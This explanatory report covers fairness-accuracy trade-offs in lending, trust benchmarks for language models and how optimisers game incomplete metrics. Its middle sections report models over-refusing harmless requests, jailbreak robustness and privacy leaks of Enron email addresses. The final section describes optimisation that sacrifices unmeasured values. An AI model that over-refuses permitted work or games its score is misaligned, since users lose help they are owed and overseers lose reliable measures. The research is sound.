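A regulator should not require exact equality on demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. If base rates differ between groups, even a perfect model fails demographic parity. A bank could then avoid violating any of the three only by lending to nobody, which would leave its predictive values undefined.

Meding and Hagendorff warn against misusing the theorem as a reason to give up on measuring fairness. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise argues that people can build responsible AI even when fairness measures are inconsistent. But someone has to decide which gaps matter most, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must make that ethical choice explicitly for each setting.

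The choice of fairness measure depends on what happens to people after the prediction. Suppose a higher-risk label adds a year to a sentence. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.6 months longer than white ones, so a limit on the gap in false positive rates would make sense. If the label instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the main harm would be missing people who needed it. COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones, so the same errors would put white defendants at a disadvantage.

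Whatever the regulator chooses, it should ask for each group's base rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value, because an auditor can use Chouldechova's formula to check these figures against each other without seeing any loan files. If the bank reported a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and a predictive value of 85.7% for both groups, the figures for group B could not all be correct with a base rate of 40%.

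## How much accuracy does fairness cost?

A bank that has to satisfy a regulator's chosen fairness measure can lose a lot of accuracy, a little or none, depending mainly on whether it was already making the best use of its data.

### The cost in the lending example

The bank's model approves 560 people in group A and 440 in group B, so the bank could equalise selection rates by approving 120 more people in group B. Of the 560 people the model rejected in that group, 80 would repay. If the bank picks the 120 at random from those 560, about 17 will repay and 103 will default, and accuracy will fall from 80% to 75.7%.

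The bank can do better by using its predictions. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approval is the correct decision with probability p, and rejection with probability 1 − p. Switching from rejection to approval therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Approving someone with a 50% chance of repaying yields as many correct decisions on average as rejecting them, while approving someone with a 10% chance yields 0.8 fewer. Suppose that 160 of the rejected applicants in group B have a 35% chance of repaying and the other 400 have a 6% chance, so the group still has 80 expected repayers among those rejected. Suppose also that 100 of the approved applicants in group A have only a 60% chance.

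| What the bank changes | Approvals in each group | Expected correct decisions, of 2,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 560 and 440 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Approves 120 more in B at random | 560 | 1,514 | 75.7% |
| Approves 120 in B with a 35% chance | 560 | 1,564 | 78.2% |
| Approves 20 in B with a 35% chance and rejects 100 in A with a 60% chance | 460 | 1,574 | 78.7% |

The most accurate option is another case of levelling down, because it takes loans away from 100 people in group A and gives only 20 more to group B.

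Accuracy also measures the bank's losses only crudely, because it counts a default and the rejection of a good customer as equal errors. If a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns, the bank starts with a profit of 800 − 2 × 200 = 400 units, where one unit is the profit on a repaid loan. The 120 random approvals would cut accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points but would cut profit by almost half, to about 211 units.

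### The best possible rules

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) compare fairness with the decision-maker's utility, which can be accuracy, profit or anything else that depends on the decision and the outcome. They measure fairness with a single score, such as the gap in selection rates between groups. A decision rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other rule based on the same data can improve either fairness or utility without worsening the other.

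They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to each person's probability of success, and that the cut-off can differ between groups. The reason is easiest to see for selection rates. Suppose a bank approves someone in group B with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects someone in the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping the two decisions raises the bank's utility without changing the group's selection rate, so the original rule wasn't on the frontier. The bank can keep making such swaps until everyone it approves in the group has a higher chance of repaying than everyone it rejects.

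When utility is accuracy and fairness is the gap in selection rates, there is a formula for the cut-offs, which Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) use in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*:

cut-off for group A = 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)

cut-off for group B = 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

Here π is a group's share of all applicants, and λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a smaller gap. In the lending example, both shares are one half, so λ = 0.15 gives cut-offs of 65% and 35%. These cut-offs produce the last row of the table if the bank approves 20 of the 160 people exactly at group B's cut-off. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, its cut-off would move nine times as far as group A's, because each decision has a larger effect on a small group's rate.

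### When the best rule rejects the best applicants

With some fairness scores, the frontier includes rules that favour people who are *less* likely to succeed. This can happen when the score accounts for how a decision affects the person. For example, a loan can hurt someone who defaults.

Suppose a borrower gains 1 unit from a loan they repay and loses 1 from a loan they default on, while the bank gains 1 and loses 0.5. If an applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, then on average the applicant gains 0.8 from a loan and the bank gains 0.85. If the chance is 60%, the applicant gains 0.2 on average and the bank gains 0.4.

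Now suppose fairness means equal average benefit, and the bank closes the gap by lowering the better-off group's benefit. Rejecting one applicant with a 90% chance lowers it as much as rejecting four with a 60% chance. Rejecting the one costs the bank 0.85, while rejecting the four costs 1.6, so the bank loses least by rejecting its safest applicant. If fairness meant equal selection rates instead, each rejection would narrow the gap equally, and the bank would reject its riskiest applicants first.

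Wilms and Heitz simulated two groups with these payoffs. Once the gap in average benefit had shrunk to 0.18, the best rule approved everyone in one group, including people whom approval would probably harm. To shrink the gap further, it rejected the people in that group who were most likely to succeed. Wilms and Heitz note that the payoffs are realistic for a treatment that saves the lives of sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. In that case, the rule would withhold treatment from the patients in one group who were most likely to need it.

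For scores based on a group's average benefit, this can happen only if a favourable decision helps some people on average and harms others. Earlier research found that it can also happen under predictive parity, since a bank can make its approvals in group A less reliable by rejecting the safest applicants. A score that counts only the worse-off group's average benefit avoids the problem here, because hurting the other group doesn't improve the score.

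The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which constrains two error rates.

### Unavoidable, negligible or an artefact

Researchers disagree about how much the trade-off between fairness and accuracy matters. In theory, some trade-off is unavoidable once a model is as accurate as it can be. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains why this is true for error rates. If the most accurate model makes more errors in one group, and nobody can improve its predictions for that group, the only way to equalise the errors is to make more in the other group.

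*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates the level of accuracy above which equalising selection rates must reduce accuracy. A perfect model in the lending example would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. Someone who knew every outcome could equalise the rates by changing 200 of those decisions, which would leave accuracy at 90%. So for any model that is at most 90% accurate, there is a rule with equal selection rates that is at least as accurate. The bank's model is only 80% accurate, so the bank can't defend its 12-point gap just by pointing out that base rates differ.

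However, this proof lets the rule depend on who will repay, which the bank doesn't know. Using only the probabilities assumed above, the bank can reach at most 78.7% accuracy with equal selection rates. Laufer and colleagues accept that a rule can exist even if no reasonable model can find it.

The best-known evidence that the cost is negligible comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four ways of allocating limited help:

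- mental health outreach in a Kansas county for 500 people at risk of being jailed
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 pupils in El Salvador at risk of dropping out
- advice for 1,000 school fundraising projects that might not reach their goals

Fairness here meant equal true positive rates, so that people who needed help had the same chance of getting it in each group. Without correction, the Kansas models' true positive rate was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity between pupils in El Salvador was as large as 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues used past data to choose a separate cut-off for each group, then tested the cut-offs on later data. Disparities shrank substantially, while the share of selected cases that needed help changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four settings.

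These problems are real and the test on later data was demanding, but the result may not carry over to lending. Each program had a fixed number of places, so the correction swapped people close to the cut-off, whose predicted needs were probably similar. Equal selection rates can require much larger changes when base rates differ. US lenders also have less freedom to use separate cut-offs. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lending decisions based on race or sex, and that people commonly take this to rule out separate models for different groups.

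Others argue that the trade-off often comes from biased records. Suppose that 600 people in group B would repay, as in group A, but the bank's files wrongly list 200 of them as defaulters. A model that approves exactly the 600 true repayers in each group makes no mistakes and has equal selection rates, but its accuracy measured against the files is 90%. A model that reproduces the files appears to be 100% accurate but rejects 200 people who would repay. The apparent 10-point loss of accuracy from equal selection rates is entirely due to errors in the records.

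*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes work by Wick and colleagues that makes this argument. When they tested models on simulated fair outcomes instead of biased ones, fairness and accuracy rose together. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes as unfavourable in the training data. Even a weak bias of this kind made models noticeably less fair, and label bias did more damage than having too few people from that group in the data.

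The objection is only as strong as the evidence that the records are biased. Researchers running a simulation assume the answer, since they decide what the fair outcomes are. A real bank would need outside evidence, for example that its clerks had been more lenient with some borrowers than with others. If the groups really repay at different rates, correcting the records won't remove the trade-off.

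### Systems inside the frontier

These views can be reconciled, because the trade-off is unavoidable only on the frontier and many systems fall short of it. Wilms and Heitz showed this with an algorithm that Liu and Vicente published in 2022 specifically to balance accuracy and fairness. On a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, applying simple cut-offs to an ordinary model's probabilities gave clearly better combinations of accuracy and equal selection rates than the algorithm did.

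Liu and Vicente's algorithm may have done worse partly because it wasn't given each person's group, which the cut-offs could depend on. But that doesn't explain the whole difference. When accuracy is all that matters, the best cut-off is 50% for everyone, so using the group doesn't help. The algorithm was still less accurate in that case, because it approved some people below 50% and rejected some above.

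When the algorithm had to reduce the gap between groups, it came close to using a different cut-off for each group. It had no access to group membership, but other characteristics in the data could stand in for it. A law that only bans the use of race or sex as an input may therefore fail to prevent group-specific treatment, and it makes that treatment harder to see.

Better information makes better combinations of fairness and accuracy possible. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites studies in which researchers improved both by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. A bank that starts using rent records might likewise be able to approve more people in group B without more defaults.

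### Estimating the frontier from limited data

Measuring how far a system is from the frontier requires an estimate of where the frontier is. Wilms and Heitz show that an auditor can make this estimate by knowing how the probabilities are distributed in each group, without a good prediction for each person. For example, the auditor might know that 16% of the people in group B have a 35% chance of repaying. The auditor can then try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the best.

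Sharma and colleagues do something similar with "soft labels", which give each person's probability of an outcome instead of a yes or no. Their method needs only these probabilities and each person's group. On real datasets, the lowest achievable error rates it estimated were below those of competing methods, except for one that estimated a different limit. But if the probabilities come from a poor model, the estimated frontier may be wrong.

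Limited data can also shift errors from one group to another. Fallah and colleagues analysed the case where one linear model makes predictions for two groups and fairness means similar prediction errors for both. Estimating the model from a sample always raises the combined error somewhat, but it can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. A lender that intends to weight both groups equally may therefore favour one in practice. Their upper bound on the gap between the intended and actual result shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

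Their results also suggest which data to collect. If the same characteristics predict repayment similarly in both groups, a lender should collect more data on the group that matters more to its objective or whose outcomes are noisier. If the groups differ greatly and the lender doesn't already know what its applicants are like, it should collect repayment data on a similar number of people from each group.

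Another problem for lenders is that they see repayment only for the people they approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that works despite this gap and checks whether a better rule exists. A rule counts as better if it is at least as accurate for *both* groups and at least as fair, and improves on at least one of these. This excludes rules that become fairer by being less accurate for either group, which a comparison based on overall accuracy would allow.

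### Equally accurate models that differ in fairness

Two models can be equally accurate and still treat groups very differently, because accuracy counts mistakes without regard to who suffers them. The bank's model makes 400 mistakes. Another model could make the same number, distributed like this:

| | Bank's model, group A | Bank's model, group B | Other model, group A | Other model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
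| Repayers rejected | 120 | 80 | 150 | 50 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 | 120 | 50 | 150 |
| Approvals | 560 | 440 | 500 | 500 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but the gap in selection rates is 12 percentage points for the bank's model and zero for the other. The other model doesn't satisfy equalized odds, which is expected given the impossibility results.

A developer can get different models just by retraining with different random choices, such as which examples to include. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, did this thousands of times with public data on income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%.

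In a disparate-impact case under US discrimination law, the person suing first shows that a practice disadvantages a group. The company can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need equally well. If many equally accurate models exist, a company that never looked for a fairer one is in a weak position.

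Companies object that such a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. After each new model, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on how much one more is likely to reduce the gap, and the company stops when that reduction is worth less than the cost of training another model. The expected gain falls quickly because each new model has to beat the best one so far. After 60 random models, the chance that the next has the smallest gap yet is 1 in 61. By then, the expected gain in the experiments had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model. Training about four million models cost roughly $165 in computing time.

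Real lenders have far more data than the 3,000 examples used for each of these experiments, so their models would cost more to train and would probably vary less. The stopping rule also shows only whether a company should continue the kind of search it chose to run. A bank could retrain one unsuitable type of model a hundred times and prove that retraining it again would hardly help, without ever trying the rent records. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore recommends searching across different types of model as well as within one, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

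### Gains that disappear on new data

Part of the gain from such a search is luck, because of the regressional effect. To measure how much of the gain remains on new data, Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random samples of the training data, chose from 100 of them the one with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and checked it on a third. They repeated this 2,000 times for each type of model.

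| Dataset | Type of model | Average change in the gap on new data, in percentage points | How often the chosen model really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Decision tree | −4.5 | 73% |
| Adult (income) | Logistic regression | −1.7 | 64% |
| Adult (income) | Random forest | −1.0 | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | −0.2 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | −1.4 | 1.8% |
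| German Credit | Random forest | −0.6 | 1.3% |

On the income data, all three reductions were statistically significant. The random forest became slightly better at telling high earners from others, while logistic regression became slightly worse. On the German data, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Choosing at random among 100 models would find the best one 1% of the time, so the search there did little better than chance. The German dataset is much smaller, and its models had only a tiny gap to begin with.

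Choosing a different model does not always remove a disparity. In Kansas, every uncorrected model that Rodolfa and colleagues tried had a significant disparity, and only the separate cut-offs removed it.

A company can exploit the luck by reporting the gap on the same data it used to choose the model, a practice that Black and colleagues call "D-hacking". The other side in a lawsuit can exploit luck too. Suppose a bank chose between two models that looked equally fair during development. If later data show that the other model was fairer, a rejected applicant can use that against the bank, although the bank had no way of knowing when it chose.

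Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example of a lending rule that scores well on existing data but that no bank could use. It approves every known repayer in the bank's old files and everyone in its new files, so it has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work, and that courts have to ask whether a model can *reasonably* be expected to be as accurate and significantly fairer on future applicants. They also advise against punishing companies for having tested and rejected a model that later proves fairer, since an honest search will often reject such models.

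Finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but Laufer and colleagues proved that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to that one as it likes. Access is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward searches need the trained model or a large part of its training data. According to Wilms and Heitz, the paper's method needs only test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data.

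### Who still has to search

US lenders now face less legal pressure to look for fairer models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was urging them to do so in 2023, but its new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in force since July 21, 2026, removes disparate impact as a basis for claims, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

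The change is not yet settled, because two nonprofit groups challenged the bureau's rule in federal court in October, as *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) notes that disparate-impact claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, such as New Jersey's. A lender therefore has a stronger legal reason to search for a fairer model when it offers mortgages than when it issues credit cards, even if the fairer model would lose equally little accuracy in both cases.

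## Which trust properties of language models improve together, and which conflict?

Language models that are more factually accurate also tend to write more secure code. Models that are harder to trick into harmful answers tend to refuse more harmless requests. Privacy scores are only weakly related to most other trust scores. These patterns come from comparing different models, but studies that change one model at a time suggest that the conflicts are at least partly avoidable.

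### Nine scores for 121 models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, ran 46 tests on 121 models and sorted the tests into nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary use: factual accuracy, secure code, safety alignment (avoiding harmful content) and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Three cover robustness to subtly altered text, to unfamiliar writing styles, and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. The last two cover privacy and fairness.

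Every test yields a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The score is usually the share of acceptable answers, but some tests convert another statistic. One privacy test calculates the correlation r between a model's judgements about privacy and people's, then rescales it as (r + 1)/2, so a model whose judgements are uncorrelated with people's still gets 50. A fairness test on income predictions uses 1 − V, where V measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the predictions depend on characteristics such as sex. A model that guessed incomes at random would score close to 100. Each group's score is the plain average of its tests, and the overall score is the plain average of the nine groups.

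A higher over-refusal score means that a model refuses *fewer* harmless requests, so a negative correlation with a safety score indicates a conflict.

| Pair of scores | Correlation across models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to altered text and to unfamiliar styles | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Factual accuracy and secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
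| Over-refusal score and safety alignment | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Over-refusal score and jailbreak resistance | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

Privacy is nearly unrelated to most other scores, though it is linked with safety alignment. Its eight correlations have an average size of 0.13 (interval 0.06 to 0.21), and six of them are not statistically significant.

Both conflicts are fairly weak. By the squared correlations, jailbreak resistance accounts for about 15% of the variation in over-refusal scores, and safety alignment for about 5%. The intervals are probably too narrow because many of the models are closely related, including at least seven that are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

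### Whether safety requires needless refusals

A correlation across models doesn't show that developers must give up one property to get another. Suppose a model refuses every request whose estimated risk is above some cut-off, and so refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A stricter cut-off might raise these figures to 97% and 25%. But a model that was better at telling the two kinds of request apart could refuse 97% of the harmful ones and only 5% of the harmless ones. The bank in the lending example could likewise either move its cut-offs or start using rent records. Real models differ both in their cut-offs and in how well they tell requests apart, and the correlation mixes the effects of the two.

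Successive models from the same company show both patterns. The table gives changes in aiXamine's scores, rounded to whole points.

| Older and newer model | Factual accuracy | Fairness | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6 | +1 | −2 | +28 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | +10 | +16 | +6 | +21 | +4 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini | +6 | +1 | −22 | +39 | −7 |
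| Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | −8 | +1 | +1 | +26 | −6 |

All four newer models resist jailbreaks much better than their older counterparts. Anthropic's and Google's also refuse fewer harmless requests, while OpenAI's and xAI's refuse more. Accuracy and fairness rose together in three of the four pairs, and Gemini improved on all five scores. Most of these models are small and cheap, and Deniz and colleagues last tested them in late 2025, so the figures may not apply to today's strongest models.

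Other studies disagree about how common the conflict is. According to *PowerBench* (2026), two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a correlation of only −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones across 21 open models. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, a range that includes aiXamine's −0.39. The unsafe-answer rates were also unreliable, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Two AI judges' rates had a correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal.

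On OR-Bench in that study, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and answered 0.2% of harmful ones unsafely. For Airavata-7B, an Indian model, the figures were 41% and 12%. Frequent refusal therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and a model can do well on both measures.

The size of the conflict also depends on which harmless requests a test includes. aiXamine's over-refusal score averages four tests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored between 87 and 96 on three of them but only 15 on OR-Bench, whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. Its overall score of 72 is due mostly to these borderline prompts, so it doesn't mean that the model refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests of every kind.

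The safety alignment and over-refusal tests also overlap, because a dataset called WildGuard supplies 754 harmful prompts for the first and 971 harmless ones for the second. A model that tends to refuse prompts in WildGuard's style would gain on the first score and lose on the second, which would exaggerate the conflict. XSTest could have the opposite effect. It pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones, and if the over-refusal score gives credit for refusing the unsafe ones, it partly measures safety.

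### The fall in GPT-5's privacy score

In aiXamine, GPT-5 scores 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. Deniz and colleagues consider this the most dramatic case of a wider pattern, since they count privacy declines in five of the seven model families they compared.

The comparison is weaker than it seems because the model labelled GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, and one of the four privacy tests accounts for 21.6 of the 21.7 points lost. That test prompts models for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company, and the score on it dropped from 96 to 10. On the other three tests, GPT-4o averages 89.4 and GPT-5 mini 89.1. GPT-5 mini did slightly better at not reproducing personal details from court documents.

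The Enron result could still matter, because a model that gives out these email addresses might also give out private ones. But addresses within a company usually follow a pattern, so a more capable model may be working them out rather than remembering them. Telling the two apart would require testing with addresses that don't follow a pattern.

The overall gain also depends on one score, jailbreak resistance. It rose by 39 points, which adds 4.3 points to an average of nine scores, and the overall score would have fallen without that increase.

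A single privacy score can be hard to interpret because it may average tests that move in opposite directions. From Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the score for declining requests for personal information rose from 92 to 99, while the Enron score fell from 63 to 47. Such an average may correlate weakly with everything else, so privacy's apparent independence could be partly due to how Deniz and colleagues built the score.

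### How the weights change the ranking

Equal weights make sense only if a user cares equally about all nine properties. Deniz and colleagues therefore took the 15 models with the best overall scores and ranked them under six sets of weights, each meant for a different kind of user.

| Intended use | Properties with extra weight | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | GPT-5 mini |
| Healthcare | Factual accuracy, privacy, safety alignment | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
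| Writing code | Secure code, robustness to altered text, jailbreak resistance | GPT-5 mini |
| Customer service | Fairness, few needless refusals, robustness to unfamiliar styles | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Content moderation | Safety alignment, jailbreak resistance, few needless refusals | GPT-5 mini |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o |

Switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o moved the most, from first place for research to fourteenth for writing code. Its lead in research depends heavily on its privacy score, and therefore on the Enron test.

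The 15 models can easily move many places in the ranking because their general scores are close together, between 75.0 and 81.8. The top group is more stable than the exact order. When Deniz and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of weights, eight different models came first at least once, but one of the top four by general score came first 82% of the time. A buyer can use the general score to draw up a shortlist, but should choose from that list based on the properties that matter for the job.

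### Larger versions of the same model

Comparing sizes within a family comes closer to a controlled experiment, because the models share an architecture and the later stages of training. Between the versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, these scores changed as follows:

- factual accuracy rose from 32 to 69
- fairness rose from 42 to 59
- jailbreak resistance rose from 55 to 99
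- the over-refusal score rose from 69 to 79
- safety alignment fell from 95 to 85
- privacy fell from 66 to 51.

Accuracy and fairness improved together, while privacy got worse. Jailbreak resistance and over-refusal both improved, although they conflict across all 121 models. The overall score rose by 14 points over this range but by only 3 more from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, so a larger model is not reliably more trustworthy.

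### Further training on a specialist subject

A hospital or law firm may train a small general model further on texts from its own field. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) tested the effects of such training with three models and three fields, measuring truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests before and after.

Gemma-2 2B got worse on both measures after medical training. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.53 to 0.46, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to about 12%. Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more truthful after legal training, with its score rising from 0.43 to 0.46, while its failures to refuse rose only from 8.5% to about 10%. Across the two models that initially refused most harmful requests, the failure rate rose by 3.3 percentage points on average.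 Training a model for a new field can therefore worsen both properties, or improve one while only slightly worsening the other, and a developer has to test the finished model to find out which has happened.

Attempts to preserve safety can reduce it. When Paramkusham mixed general safety data into the training, the share of harmful requests that the same two models failed to refuse rose by another 9.6 percentage points on average. A likely reason is that most examples in that data were helpful answers rather than refusals.

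An earlier version of the study reported a collapse in safety for Llama 3.2 1B, which appeared not to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The program that counted refusals recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed phrases such as "I can’t" that the model had written with a curly one. The corrected figure was 10%.

### Making a model smaller

Developers shrink language models to run them on cheaper hardware. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of shrinking models, using scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness.

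*Pruning* sets a model's less important internal weights to zero. Under one strict form of it, Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score doubled from 36 to 72, while ethics fell from 81 to 60, robustness from 72 to 47 and privacy from 49 to 42. Despite this apparent trade-off, the model may not have become fairer in any useful sense, because a damaged model that answers more randomly also shows less of a pattern by sex or race.

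*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits. With one common method, none of the four scores for Qwen2.5-7B changed by more than 1.4 points. The scores of smaller models were less stable. With the same method, Llama-3.2-3B's fairness score rose by 16 points and its privacy score fell by almost 3.

In *distillation*, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 0.9 and 2.5 points on each of the four scores after learning from a 7-billion-parameter one. Lin and colleagues credit the larger model, but they didn't train another copy of the smaller model on the same texts without the larger one, so the texts may explain the gains.

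Distillation can also sharply lower a model's trust scores. In aiXamine, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than the original in all nine groups, and its score for robustness to altered text fell from 56.9 to 2.6. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to a training method in which the smaller model only copies finished answers and never gets feedback on its own answers.

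### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers worry that making these models safer makes them worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define it as an inevitable loss of general performance. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues that compared two sets of safety data and found that the set that improved safety more also reduced ability more.

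Newer results suggest that safety training doesn't inevitably weaken reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning tasks together, removing the part of any safety update that conflicted with reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Its average on five mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, though its score on one coding test fell by six points. A 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly on average.

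The larger cost was over-refusal. Sun and colleagues compared several training methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, using a narrower set of safety tests:

| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.0 |

Adding harmless prompts, which the model should answer, cut needless refusals by more than half and lowered the safety score by only three points. SafeChain improved both figures but left the model far less safe than the other methods did. No model in the table has both a safety score above 90 and a refusal rate as low as the original model's.

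The training data seems to matter as much as the amount of training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning reduce a model's ability less, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports good results from safety examples that the model generates itself. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that safety training can also increase over-refusal in models that take images as input.

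A developer choosing between these methods needs safety, ability and over-refusal figures for the same version of a model. Sun and colleagues' main ability results are for the version that refuses 47.7% of harmless prompts, so they don't show whether the more helpful version reasons equally well.

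## Does balancing several measures make gaming harder?

Balancing several measures makes gaming harder when a trick that raises one score lowers another. It helps less when the measures share a weakness, and it doesn't directly protect properties that nobody measures.

Many of the tricks described so far would fail against a second measure that covers what they sacrifice. A language model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusing dangerous requests and the worst possible score for over-refusal. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but its accuracy is zero. A bank that closes a gap by turning away good customers in group A would fall below a minimum approval rate for that group.

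Several measures of the *same* property can help in another way, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of five safety tests has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.7 points, and adding more such tests can't bring it below 7.1.

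### What happens to properties outside the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what an optimiser does with an incomplete list of what people value. They make these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The optimiser's score rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others.
- Resources are limited, and lowering one attribute frees resources for another.
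- The optimiser pursues the highest possible score, and nobody changes the score along the way.

In their example, a content platform cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The platform rewards its ranking algorithm only for revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen for illustration, the result looks like this:

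| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises and then falls below where it began.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this must happen. For any level of total value, however low, full optimisation of any incomplete score ends at or below that level if two conditions hold. Going too far in any direction must always lead to a state that is impossible or worse than that level, and an omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of the other attributes.

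The proof starts from the state with the highest score among all possible states that are at least as good as the chosen level. The optimiser can then lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that counts towards the score. This raises the score, so the state with the highest score overall must fall below the chosen level.

The damage is unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse. On the platform, no attribute can fall below zero, and adding measures helps a lot. Full optimisation ends at a total of 10 if the score covers one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. With three, the platform ends up better off than it started. But if community well-being could keep falling without limit, a score covering three attributes would guarantee no better outcome than a score covering one.

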